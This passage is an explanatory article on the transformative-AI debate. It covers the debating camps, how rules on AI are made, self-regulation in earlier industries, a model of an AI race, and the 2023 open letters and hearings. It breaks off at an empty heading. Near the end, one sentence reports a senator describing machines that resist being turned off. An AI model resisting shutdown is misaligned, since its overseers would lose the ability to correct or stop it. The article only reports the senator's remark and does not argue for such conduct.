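# Public debate over transformative AI and the AI industry's response to regulation

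## What is being debated and how rules on AI are made

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, politicians and the heads of AI companies have argued in public over how soon such AI might arrive, how dangerous it would be, and who should set rules for the companies trying to build it. In that time, the companies have testified, made voluntary promises, lobbied, paid for election campaigns and, in 2026, proposed limits on themselves.

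### The terms

Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropist, defined transformative AI in detail in 2016. His definition is based on an AI's effects on things like the world economy and state power, not on its capabilities. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Transformative AI* uses this difference to distinguish the term from others such as "artificial general intelligence". Human-level AI would certainly be transformative, since machines could then do most people's work, but transformative AI need not be human-level. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* raises the possibility of an AI that transforms the world but is too unlike a human mind to be usefully compared with one. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI timelines, set the threshold for transformative AI at growth in gross world product of 20–30% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades.

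Most people who call AI "transformative" do not have such a large change in mind. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collects examples from Deloitte, PwC, the Brookings Institution and the White House in which it is unclear what kind or level of change the writer meant. A banker and a campaigner can therefore agree that AI will "transform society" and still disagree about the questions that matter for policy.

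A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading frontier developers in late 2026. Which models count as frontier changes every few months, so lawmakers who want to regulate them have to set a threshold, usually for the amount of computation used in training.

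Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. No one has built it, though several companies have said they intend to. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In federal documents, the phrase may now also refer to ordinary AI, such as a spam filter.

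### The camps

Some people want to ban the development of superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public firmly backs it. Tens of thousands of people signed it. In the organisers' own polling, which the blogger thezvi quoted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% preferred the status quo. The statement includes no measure for either condition, so the signers could later disagree about whether the conditions had been met. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill for a permanent ban.

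The main practical objection to a ban is that it would be hard to enforce. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. The neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". The strength of this objection depends on how much hardware a dangerous model needs. While frontier training takes a huge data centre full of specialised chips, inspectors can enforce a ban by monitoring buildings. Hodak's objection becomes much stronger if the same training ever fits into a rented office, because inspectors would then have to monitor people.

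A second camp wants AI to advance more slowly, with mandatory testing. Its best-known member is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, though Hassabis added that the details still needed work. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation and rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not get ahead.

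Some critics of this position consider it too weak, while others object to an AI company setting the pace. Casar answered that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and safety experts cited in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) argued that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but asks why one of the competing companies should set its pace. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. That financial interest is a reason to want someone else to write the rules, even if Amodei is right.

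Those who want light rules include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on. They expect large gains in medicine and productivity, and many of them fear that regulation would let China take the lead. They also accuse the safety camp of regulatory capture, meaning rules that come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The Standard's guide to the factions, *Doomers and boosters*, describes their accusation that large companies use safety rules to crush rivals, and in it Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator adds that small firms cannot absorb the costs. The Trump administration has mostly sided with this camp. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) lists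 among the administration's achievements removing Biden-era AI policies and issuing an order against the "inconsistent and costly" effect of differing state laws.

Another group thinks the argument about extinction and superintelligence draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the problems of language models, is a prominent member. The group's concerns include biased hiring and face-recognition systems, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the environmental cost of data centres. Our World in Data recounts one such case of harm in the Netherlands, where the authorities, using an AI system, falsely accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. A separate group of researchers, with views close to these, regards AI as a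 powerful but "normal" technology and rejects both the utopian and the catastrophic forecasts.

These camps do not line up with political parties. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a public radio guide, reports that the socialist Sanders and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon both called for restrictions at the same Washington conference in September 2026. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulator and no American AI technology for China. People also change their positions, so the date of a quotation from an AI executive matters. According to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulation of powerful models, had softened that position by mid-2025, and by September 2026 was again saying that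 it might be time to slow down.

### How a rule is made

One simple proposal would require outside evaluators to test a frontier model before a company releases it. In the United States, such a rule would typically start with a hearing. The chair of a legislative committee chooses the witnesses, who submit written testimony and answer questions. Companies send executives, and their staff brief legislators' aides in private. Civil society groups can also testify, suggest witnesses, and supply difficult questions for the companies. Few aides know how a frontier model works, and the people who know most about it work for the companies. When officials rely on an industry for technical facts, the industry can gain influence as a result, which is called information capture.

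Next someone drafts a bill. Drafting gets little public attention, but it matters because the definitions determine who has to do what. They settle, for example, whether "release" includes use inside the company and whether "outside" excludes an evaluator whom the developer pays. Companies and advocacy groups both send proposed wording, and Amodei's outline of November 2026 is an unusually public example.

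Legislatures accept letters on a bill, but formal public comment takes place mainly at agencies. For most binding federal rules, an agency must publish its proposal, let anyone respond in writing, and answer the significant points when it issues the final version. Agencies don't count comments as votes, so thousands of copies of one letter may have less effect than a single submission with good data, which can require a reply and later serve as evidence in court. A president can also act without this step. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI, backed by a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems. By September advocacy groups were still asking the White House to make the framework public, in a request sent through Americans for Responsible Innovation (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

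Companies lobby for amendments before the vote, and they can reward or punish legislators at the next election. Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Anthropic leads a rival fundraising effort. Groups with less money rely on constituents' calls, coalition letters and the press. If both chambers pass the bill, the president or governor can still veto it. Congress can also preempt a state law by passing a federal law that overrides it. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one.

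After a law passes, an agency decides which tests count, how long evaluators get and whom to investigate first. Companies propose technical standards and meet with officials. Civil society groups can comment, file complaints, request records and push for funding to hire inspectors, without whom the law may not be enforced.

Finally, the losing side can sue. A company may argue that the agency exceeded its powers or that a disclosure requirement violates its right to free speech. An advocacy group may sue an agency that fails to act, if it can show standing, or submit a brief in someone else's case. Judges sometimes suspend a rule while a case is pending, so even a lawsuit that fails can delay the rule by a year or two.

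In the European Union, the European Commission consults the public before it proposes a law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then negotiate the text.

### Four forms of obligation

The outside-testing duty can also exist without any of these steps. How much it constrains a company depends on who can change it and what happens if the company breaks it.

| Form | Who can change or drop it | What follows a breach |
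|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy | The company, at any time | Criticism, and perhaps lost staff or customers |
| A promise made to a government | Each company, by walking away | Official displeasure |
| A code that counts as evidence of compliance with a law | The bodies that write and approve the code | The company must prove compliance some other way, and the law's penalties still apply |
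| A statute with penalties | The legislature, or a court that strikes it down | Fines or court orders |

Outside testing has already appeared in more than one of these forms. Anthropic decided on its own to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees. Its management can reverse that decision at any time, along with the other rules the company has set for itself. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes two of those rules, a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model and an experimental 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve its successors.

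The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 is a promise to the US government signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. One of its four layers of control is an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Signing was voluntary. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

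Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, developers have legal duties whether or not they sign a code of practice. They may show that they meet those duties by following an approved code or by other means. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which is a company's policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Developers that break their own framework can face fines.

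Amodei argues for starting with the voluntary forms because he thinks good practice spreads. When a safety practice draws recruits to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is plausible, but the evidence is his own account of Anthropic's hiring. It also gives no reason to expect a practice to survive once it becomes expensive.

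### A test for the debate

Political scientists have spent decades working out what separates deliberation from quarrelling. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) require that arguments rest on reasonably accurate facts and are answered by contrary arguments, that participants listen civilly and weigh arguments on their merits, whoever makes them, and that every view with substantial support gets attention. In *Measuring Political Deliberation*, Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) turned similar ideals from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas into a Discourse Quality Index, which coders use to score speeches. A speaker scores 0 for justification by giving no reason for a demand and 3 by offering two complete arguments. On counterarguments, a speaker scores 0 for ignoring one, 1 for acknowledging but disparaging it, 2 for mentioning it neutrally and 3 for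 treating it as valuable.

Two coders tried the index on 56 speeches from a British parliamentary debate on women's issues in 1998. They agreed on 91.5% of all judgments but on only 73% of those about the level of justification, so the quality of reasoning is harder to score than most other parts of the index. Every speech scored zero on willingness to compromise.

For arguments over AI rules, a working test adapted from this literature has five conditions:

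1. Speakers state their claims so that events could prove them false.
2. Both sides can see the evidence.
3. Speakers answer the strongest objections.
4. Speakers disclose their interests.
5. The debate feeds a decision.

The first condition is stricter than anything in the index, where a speech can earn full marks for two well-constructed arguments from false premises. The second follows Deliberative Polls, which give a random sample of citizens briefing papers that an advisory board has usually checked for balance. The second condition does not require every conversation to be public. Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation may improve decision making* summarises an analysis of 4,488 speeches in German, Swiss and American legislatures, which found better deliberation where party discipline was low and where legislators met in secret. Private talks about public evidence may therefore work better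 than public talks about private evidence.

Disclosure of interests makes up for being unable to measure a speaker's sincerity. Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of their index because a speaker's true preferences are not observable, but outsiders can observe what the speaker owns, sells or receives. Someone with a stake may be right, and Fishkin and Luskin's rule about judging arguments on the merits still applies, but the audience can use the stake to decide which factual claims to check first.

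The last condition comes from Fishkin's (2019) complaint in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* that public deliberation lacks "an institutional home for any connection to lawmaking". Candidates care more about winning the election than winning the argument, and party discipline leaves legislators few chances to change their minds. For a while after 400 BC, ancient Athens connected deliberation to lawmaking by requiring a panel of citizens chosen by lot to hear both sides and approve a decree of the Assembly before it became law.

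Now take a claim that opponents of AI bills often make, and made in 2024 against California's SB 1047: "This law will drive developers out of the state." It fails the first condition. "Developers" could mean five companies or fifty thousand programmers, "out" could mean a new head office or a few hires elsewhere, and there is no deadline. Suppose the law covers five companies based in the state. A version that someone could check would read:

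> Within two years of the law taking effect, at least two of the five companies it covers will move their headquarters, or more than a quarter of their research staff, to another state, and similar companies it does not cover will leave at a lower rate.

Payroll records could settle most of this. The companies could also show the legislature's analysts what they expect compliance to cost, and if they refuse, legislators have less reason to believe them. The strongest objection is that a state can apply its law to every company that offers models to its residents, wherever its offices are, in which case a company saves nothing by moving. An opponent might answer that companies will stop selling in the state, or that new ones will start elsewhere. Those are separate claims that need their own numbers. The speaker should also say whether they work for or hold shares in one of the five companies.

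The legislature has to vote before the two years are up, but it can ask both sides for their odds now and write a review into the law, with a commitment to reconsider the testing duty if the departures happen. Even then, five companies are a tiny sample, and the two that left might have done so more because of taxes or rents than because of the law. Supporters of the bill should also make predictions that can be checked. The claim that the law will prevent a catastrophe is no easier to check than the opponents' slogan. A legislature could check a prediction that, in the first two years, outside evaluators will find at least one dangerous capability that a developer's own tests missed.

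## What self-regulation achieved in earlier industries

Chemical makers, nuclear operators and biologists all restrained themselves before any law required it. Their records and some simple economic theory suggest what AI companies' voluntary promises might be worth.

### Why a firm would restrain itself

Self-regulation costs firms money, but it can also save them some, as when a factory that wastes less solvent also buys less of it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a political motive, which is that firms can head off a law by voluntarily doing just enough of what it would require. People who want a law have to organise, raise money and persuade legislators. If firms already do part of what the law would require, the law would add less, and the campaign may no longer be worth its cost.

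Here is a simplified illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to the public and would pass with probability 0.5 if advocacy groups spent 10 on a campaign. Call the value of what firms already do *v*. The law would then add only 50 − *v*, so the groups campaign only if

0.5 × (50 − *v*) > 10.

This holds for any *v* below 30. At *v* = 30, the expected gain from a campaign is 10, equal to its cost, so the groups don't run one.

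Suppose also that compliance costs firms the square of the level divided by 50. The full law would cost them 50, so firms that do nothing and face a campaign expect to pay 25. Adopting a level of 30 voluntarily costs them only 18, so they do that, and the public gets a certain benefit of 30. Had the firms done nothing, the groups would have spent 10 on a campaign with an expected gain of 25, for a net gain of 15, so the public does better with the weaker voluntary measures.

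This result depends on the early steps being cheap. If costs rose in a straight line, so that a level of 30 cost 30, firms would rather risk legislation. Voluntary promises are therefore likely to cover only the inexpensive safeguards.

Self-regulation also depends on the threat of legislation. If the chance of passage falls to 0.2, perhaps because a new president promises a veto, a campaign can gain at most 0.2 × 50 = 10, and *v* = 0 is enough to prevent one. Firms can then drop everything they volunteered, even though the danger to the public hasn't changed.

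Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory with data on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases more when membership rose. This fits the theory, but members can also pressure firms as customers or neighbours, so the threat of regulation may not explain all of the effect.

Governments sometimes sponsor voluntary agreements, offering technical help and good publicity to firms that reach certain goals. Earlier economists had mostly treated these agreements as a cheap way to get the benefits of regulation, but *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argued that they may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made an environmental tax infeasible. If so, a new agreement can be a sign that firms no longer face the threat of a tax.

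### Responsible Care and the free-rider problem

The illustration treats "firms" as a single actor, but in a real industry, every firm benefits when the industry avoids a law, including those that contributed nothing. The American chemical industry is the best-studied example of this problem.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They specified the functions companies had to perform but left the amount of pollution up to them. The pollution code required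 a firm to reduce its waste continually, but using less office paper would arguably have been enough. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. This was possible because the US government had required factories to report their toxic releases since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated normal emissions for a plant of a given size and sector, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

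Firms that joined Responsible Care were larger, better known and dirtier for their sector than those that did not. After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a measure whose typical spread was about 0.4. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this check relies only on the few firms that joined or left after the programme began. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

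The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully have cited large reductions since the programme started. But after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by only about 2 percentage points among members, compared with about 11 among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that people outside the industry may have shifted their attention to non-members.

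The study's finding is open to doubt. Its statistical models explain only a small part of why some firms improved faster than others. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study also did not measure accidents, which several of the codes addressed. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if firms joined to hide poor performance. Membership made good and bad performers look alike, and antitrust law limits how harshly competitors may punish each other.

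A defender of the programme quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes draw on outside coercion, from campaigning groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

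In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records, whose promises matter most, were less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

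The finding about threats is compatible with the model of Maxwell and colleagues, because they explain why firms volunteer at all and assume that firms then do what they volunteered to do. A threat may persuade firms to sign up, but it may take regular inspection to make them follow through.

### The nuclear operators' institute

Nuclear power is the best case for self-regulation. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the institute's methods and considered it as a model for the oil industry.

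Every two years INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each site for two weeks, some of them on loan from utilities other than the one under inspection. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year its president met privately with the 26 utility chief executives and revealed every grade. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot.

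Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities had financial reasons to earn good ratings and stay in INPO. Their mutual insurer could see the ratings, charged lower premiums to the best sites, and would probably have considered withdrawing cover from a utility that left. INPO also matched industry salaries, so it avoided the shortage of expertise that often weakens government inspectorates.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) established its authority in a case involving Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where its inspectors began reporting serious problems in December 1984. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, and its concerns prompted the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission to order the plant to shut. When the company submitted a plan for restarting, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives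 lost their jobs. Peer pressure mattered, but so did the shutdown order, which only the government could give.

Since the 1980s the nuclear industry has greatly reduced emergency shutdowns, and the oil spill commission credits it with a sixfold fall in its rate of radiation accidents. It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO. Every utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so researchers have no group of non-members to compare, as King and Lenox did, and federal regulators and insurers also inspect the plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised some INPO inspections as too lenient and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. INPO does not publish its grades, so the public cannot easily check them.

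King and Lenox point to several advantages that nuclear power had over chemicals. It had fewer companies, regulation had reduced competition between them, and the federal regulator was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Safety also tended to pay. An INPO executive quoted in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete hard for the same customers, and it's much less clear that a safer model earns more.

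Self-policing has gone badly without a strong regulator behind it. American electric utilities opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary action plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency backed off from regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. That same year, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended a voluntary programme that had let large investment banks assess their own risks, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The oil spill commission took both cases as evidence that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it.

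The nuclear arrangement is now under some strain. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Camacho found only one in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was "too early" to commit fully, and Oklo, a startup backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, said it hoped to join. The regulator plans to reduce inspections at power plants, and its chairman cites the industry's strong safety culture as part of the justification. That culture developed under a strong regulator, so its past success is weak evidence that it would last under a less strict one.

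### Asilomar and the question of who decides

In 1974 biologists went further than any of these industries and stopped some of their own work. They had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, all of them did.

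In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on terms for resuming recombinant DNA experiments after a voluntary pause of about eight months. Experiments judged riskier would need stronger containment, including weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists would still avoid the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines that it could enforce on the research it funded.

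Scientists did pause the experiments, but it's less clear that this prevented a disaster, since the experiments turned out to be safer than many had feared and the authorities later relaxed the guidelines. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The field was small, a few public agencies paid for most of the work, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Scientists who waited lost some months of research and perhaps the chance to publish first, but no company lost a market. Lawyers at the meeting also warned participants that they could be liable for accidents, and many preferred writing their own rules to having Congress do it.

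Critics objected because the organisers had confined the agenda to laboratory hazards and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. Knowing how a bacterium might escape gave the scientists no special authority over whether people should alter human genes, and they also wanted to get back to work.

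Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a different method in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for the new research. The city council called a temporary halt and appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After months of testimony, the board recommended that the research go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the federal ones. The residents largely agreed with the scientists, which weakens the argument that only experts could have handled the question.

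### Safety pledges in a simulated AI race

No comparable record exists for a race to build transformative AI. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models such a race using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Two teams at a time race for a large prize. Taking safety precautions slightly reduces a team's payoff each round. A team that skips them avoids this loss and moves 1.5 times as fast, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained.

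The paper's formulas and standard settings give the following average payoffs per round when the chance of disaster is 60%:

| A team's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Two teams that both develop safely earn 51 each, while two that both develop unsafely earn 31 each. But each team earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, so unsafe development spreads. At these settings, this conflict between individual and collective interests exists when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, safe development spreads without intervention. Below it, the teams are collectively better off taking the risk, and punishing all unsafe development would suppress work that is beneficial in the model. In practice, the regulator may not know the level of risk until it is too late.

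Han and colleagues therefore let teams choose whether to pledge safety, and punished only those that broke a pledge, by slowing them down. A team can refuse to pledge and race without penalty, but it gains little because teams that pledge play safe only with others that have pledged. A team that refuses faces an unsafe rival and gets 31, while two teams that keep their pledges get 51 each. In the simulations, open risk-taking prevailed when the danger was low, and safe conduct became much more common in the range where teams would otherwise have raced. The results were similar whether the other team or an outside institution imposed the punishment.

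The pledge is weak without sanctions. A team that pledges and then cheats gets a payoff of 61 against a partner that keeps its word, while the partner gets almost nothing. Even with a penalty, some cheats survived in the simulations if punishing them slowed the punisher as much as the offender. AI companies' promises to governments since 2023 have mostly carried no legal penalty, so they resemble this weak form of pledge more than the one that worked.

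The model also understates the case for restricting teams that openly take risks, because it assumes that a disaster harms only the team that caused it. If a real AI disaster would harm millions of bystanders, society should want safety at much lower levels of risk than the teams do, and letting a company opt out because it was open about its intentions seems much harder to justify. It is also unclear how one AI company could lawfully slow down another, which is a reason to prefer that an outside institution impose the punishment.

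*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a more recent study that Han helped to conceive, raises a further concern about when pledges might fail. If falling behind pushes developers towards unsafe work, a company may sign a pledge sincerely while it is ahead, then face the most pressure to break it once a rival overtakes it.

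## 2023: open letters, hearings and closed meetings

Before 2023, experts mostly discussed the dangers of advanced AI among themselves. In January 2015, after a private conference, researchers and industry figures signed an open letter calling for robust and beneficial AI. CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, wrote in its account that the public "also needs to be represented" in the decisions. Two years later, a similar group met at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and endorsed 23 non-binding principles for AI.

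### The pause letter

OpenAI brought the subject to a much larger audience with ChatGPT in November 2022, and on March 14, 2023 it released a stronger model, GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated March 22, called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The letter also called for a dedicated regulator, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm.

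"Pause Giant AI Experiments" justified its call for a pause partly on democratic grounds. It argued that AI labs should not decide whether to automate all jobs or build minds that might replace humans: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." It also quoted OpenAI's remark that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and replied that the point had come.

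By May 5, 27,565 people had signed the open letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, a few researchers at DeepMind, and Han, who had concluded from a model of an AI race that pledges need to be backed by sanctions. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

No frontier developer announced a pause. In May Google said it was training Gemini, which it presented in December as better than GPT-4 on most tests. The signatories had wanted developers to stop training such models. Musk had incorporated his own AI company earlier in March and launched it as xAI in July. Anthropic released Claude 2 the same month, but most comparisons put it below GPT-4, so the pause arguably would not have covered it.

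Sam Altman told the Senate in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to for the next six months. He still thought the letter was wrong to rely on a fixed period instead of on audits and safety standards, and asked whether another six months would follow the first. This was a fair objection, because the signatories had not said how to judge whether the new protocols were good enough. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, also objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Without a definition, nobody could have proved whether a company was complying.

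Some signatories never expected a pause. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told senators that he had signed "spiritually, not literally", to draw attention to the problem. The letter worked by that lower standard, since a senator was asking company executives about it within two months.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on May 30, 2023, said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, as did senior people at Microsoft and Google. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* put the number of signatories at more than 350. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

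Three chief executives signed this statement but not the March letter, most likely because the statement didn't call on them to do anything. The organisers succeeded in showing how many experts took the danger seriously, but the signatures don't indicate what any company was prepared to give up.

They also raised the question of why anyone would build something so dangerous. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, gave three answers: the benefits could be enormous, an American withdrawal would hand the technology to adversaries, and safety research often needs the most powerful models. These may all be correct, but one would expect the same answers from a company that wanted to continue for commercial reasons.

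### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

The Future of Life Institute cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper over which Timnit Gebru left Google, to support its letter. She and her co-authors objected within days, in a reply published on March 31 by her research institute, DAIR (2023). They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products produce. They agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions about AI, but said that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not make them either. Migrants, gig workers, artists and the people who filter disturbing content for AI companies should have a say, they said.

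Their claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms goes a little too far, because the signatories mentioned propaganda and asked for liability and watermarking. But the letter did not mention exploited workers or stolen data. The Conversation published the same complaint about Canada, where the innovation minister had responded publicly to the pause letter, while two letters from artists and civil liberties groups got less attention.

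In June the editors of *Nature* wrote that talk of AI doomsday suited technology firms because it encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulation. Price (2024) replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a rough ceiling on the acceptable risk to the species. In one survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%. Such answers are little more than guesses, but even a thousandth of that figure would be far above Price's ceiling.

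Price had signed the pause letter and co-founded one of the two organisations behind the 2015 conference, so he was not neutral. His argument doesn't depend on his neutrality, but it shows only that the risk deserves attention, not whether that attention comes at the expense of people AI already harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether headlines about existential risk make the public less concerned about present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American, some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present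 harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than a catastrophe. In one experiment, people who read the existential headlines expected present harms to be less serious, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the larger experiment that followed did not reproduce this result.

Five headlines can't show how months of coverage affect a government's agenda, so *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on funding and regulators' attention as open questions. The critics' causal claim is also hard to establish. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT caused both the investment boom and the worry about extinction.

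The Senate hearing of May 2023 is more direct evidence about lawmakers, and it counts against the critics. Seven weeks after the pause letter, senators asked mainly about elections, jobs, copyright, privacy and children. Near the end, Altman said they had spent most of the time on current risks, and Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks". The emphasis had shifted by July, when the chairman opened a hearing by describing machines that resist being turned off, though he still called job losses one of the worst nightmares.

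### The Senate hearings

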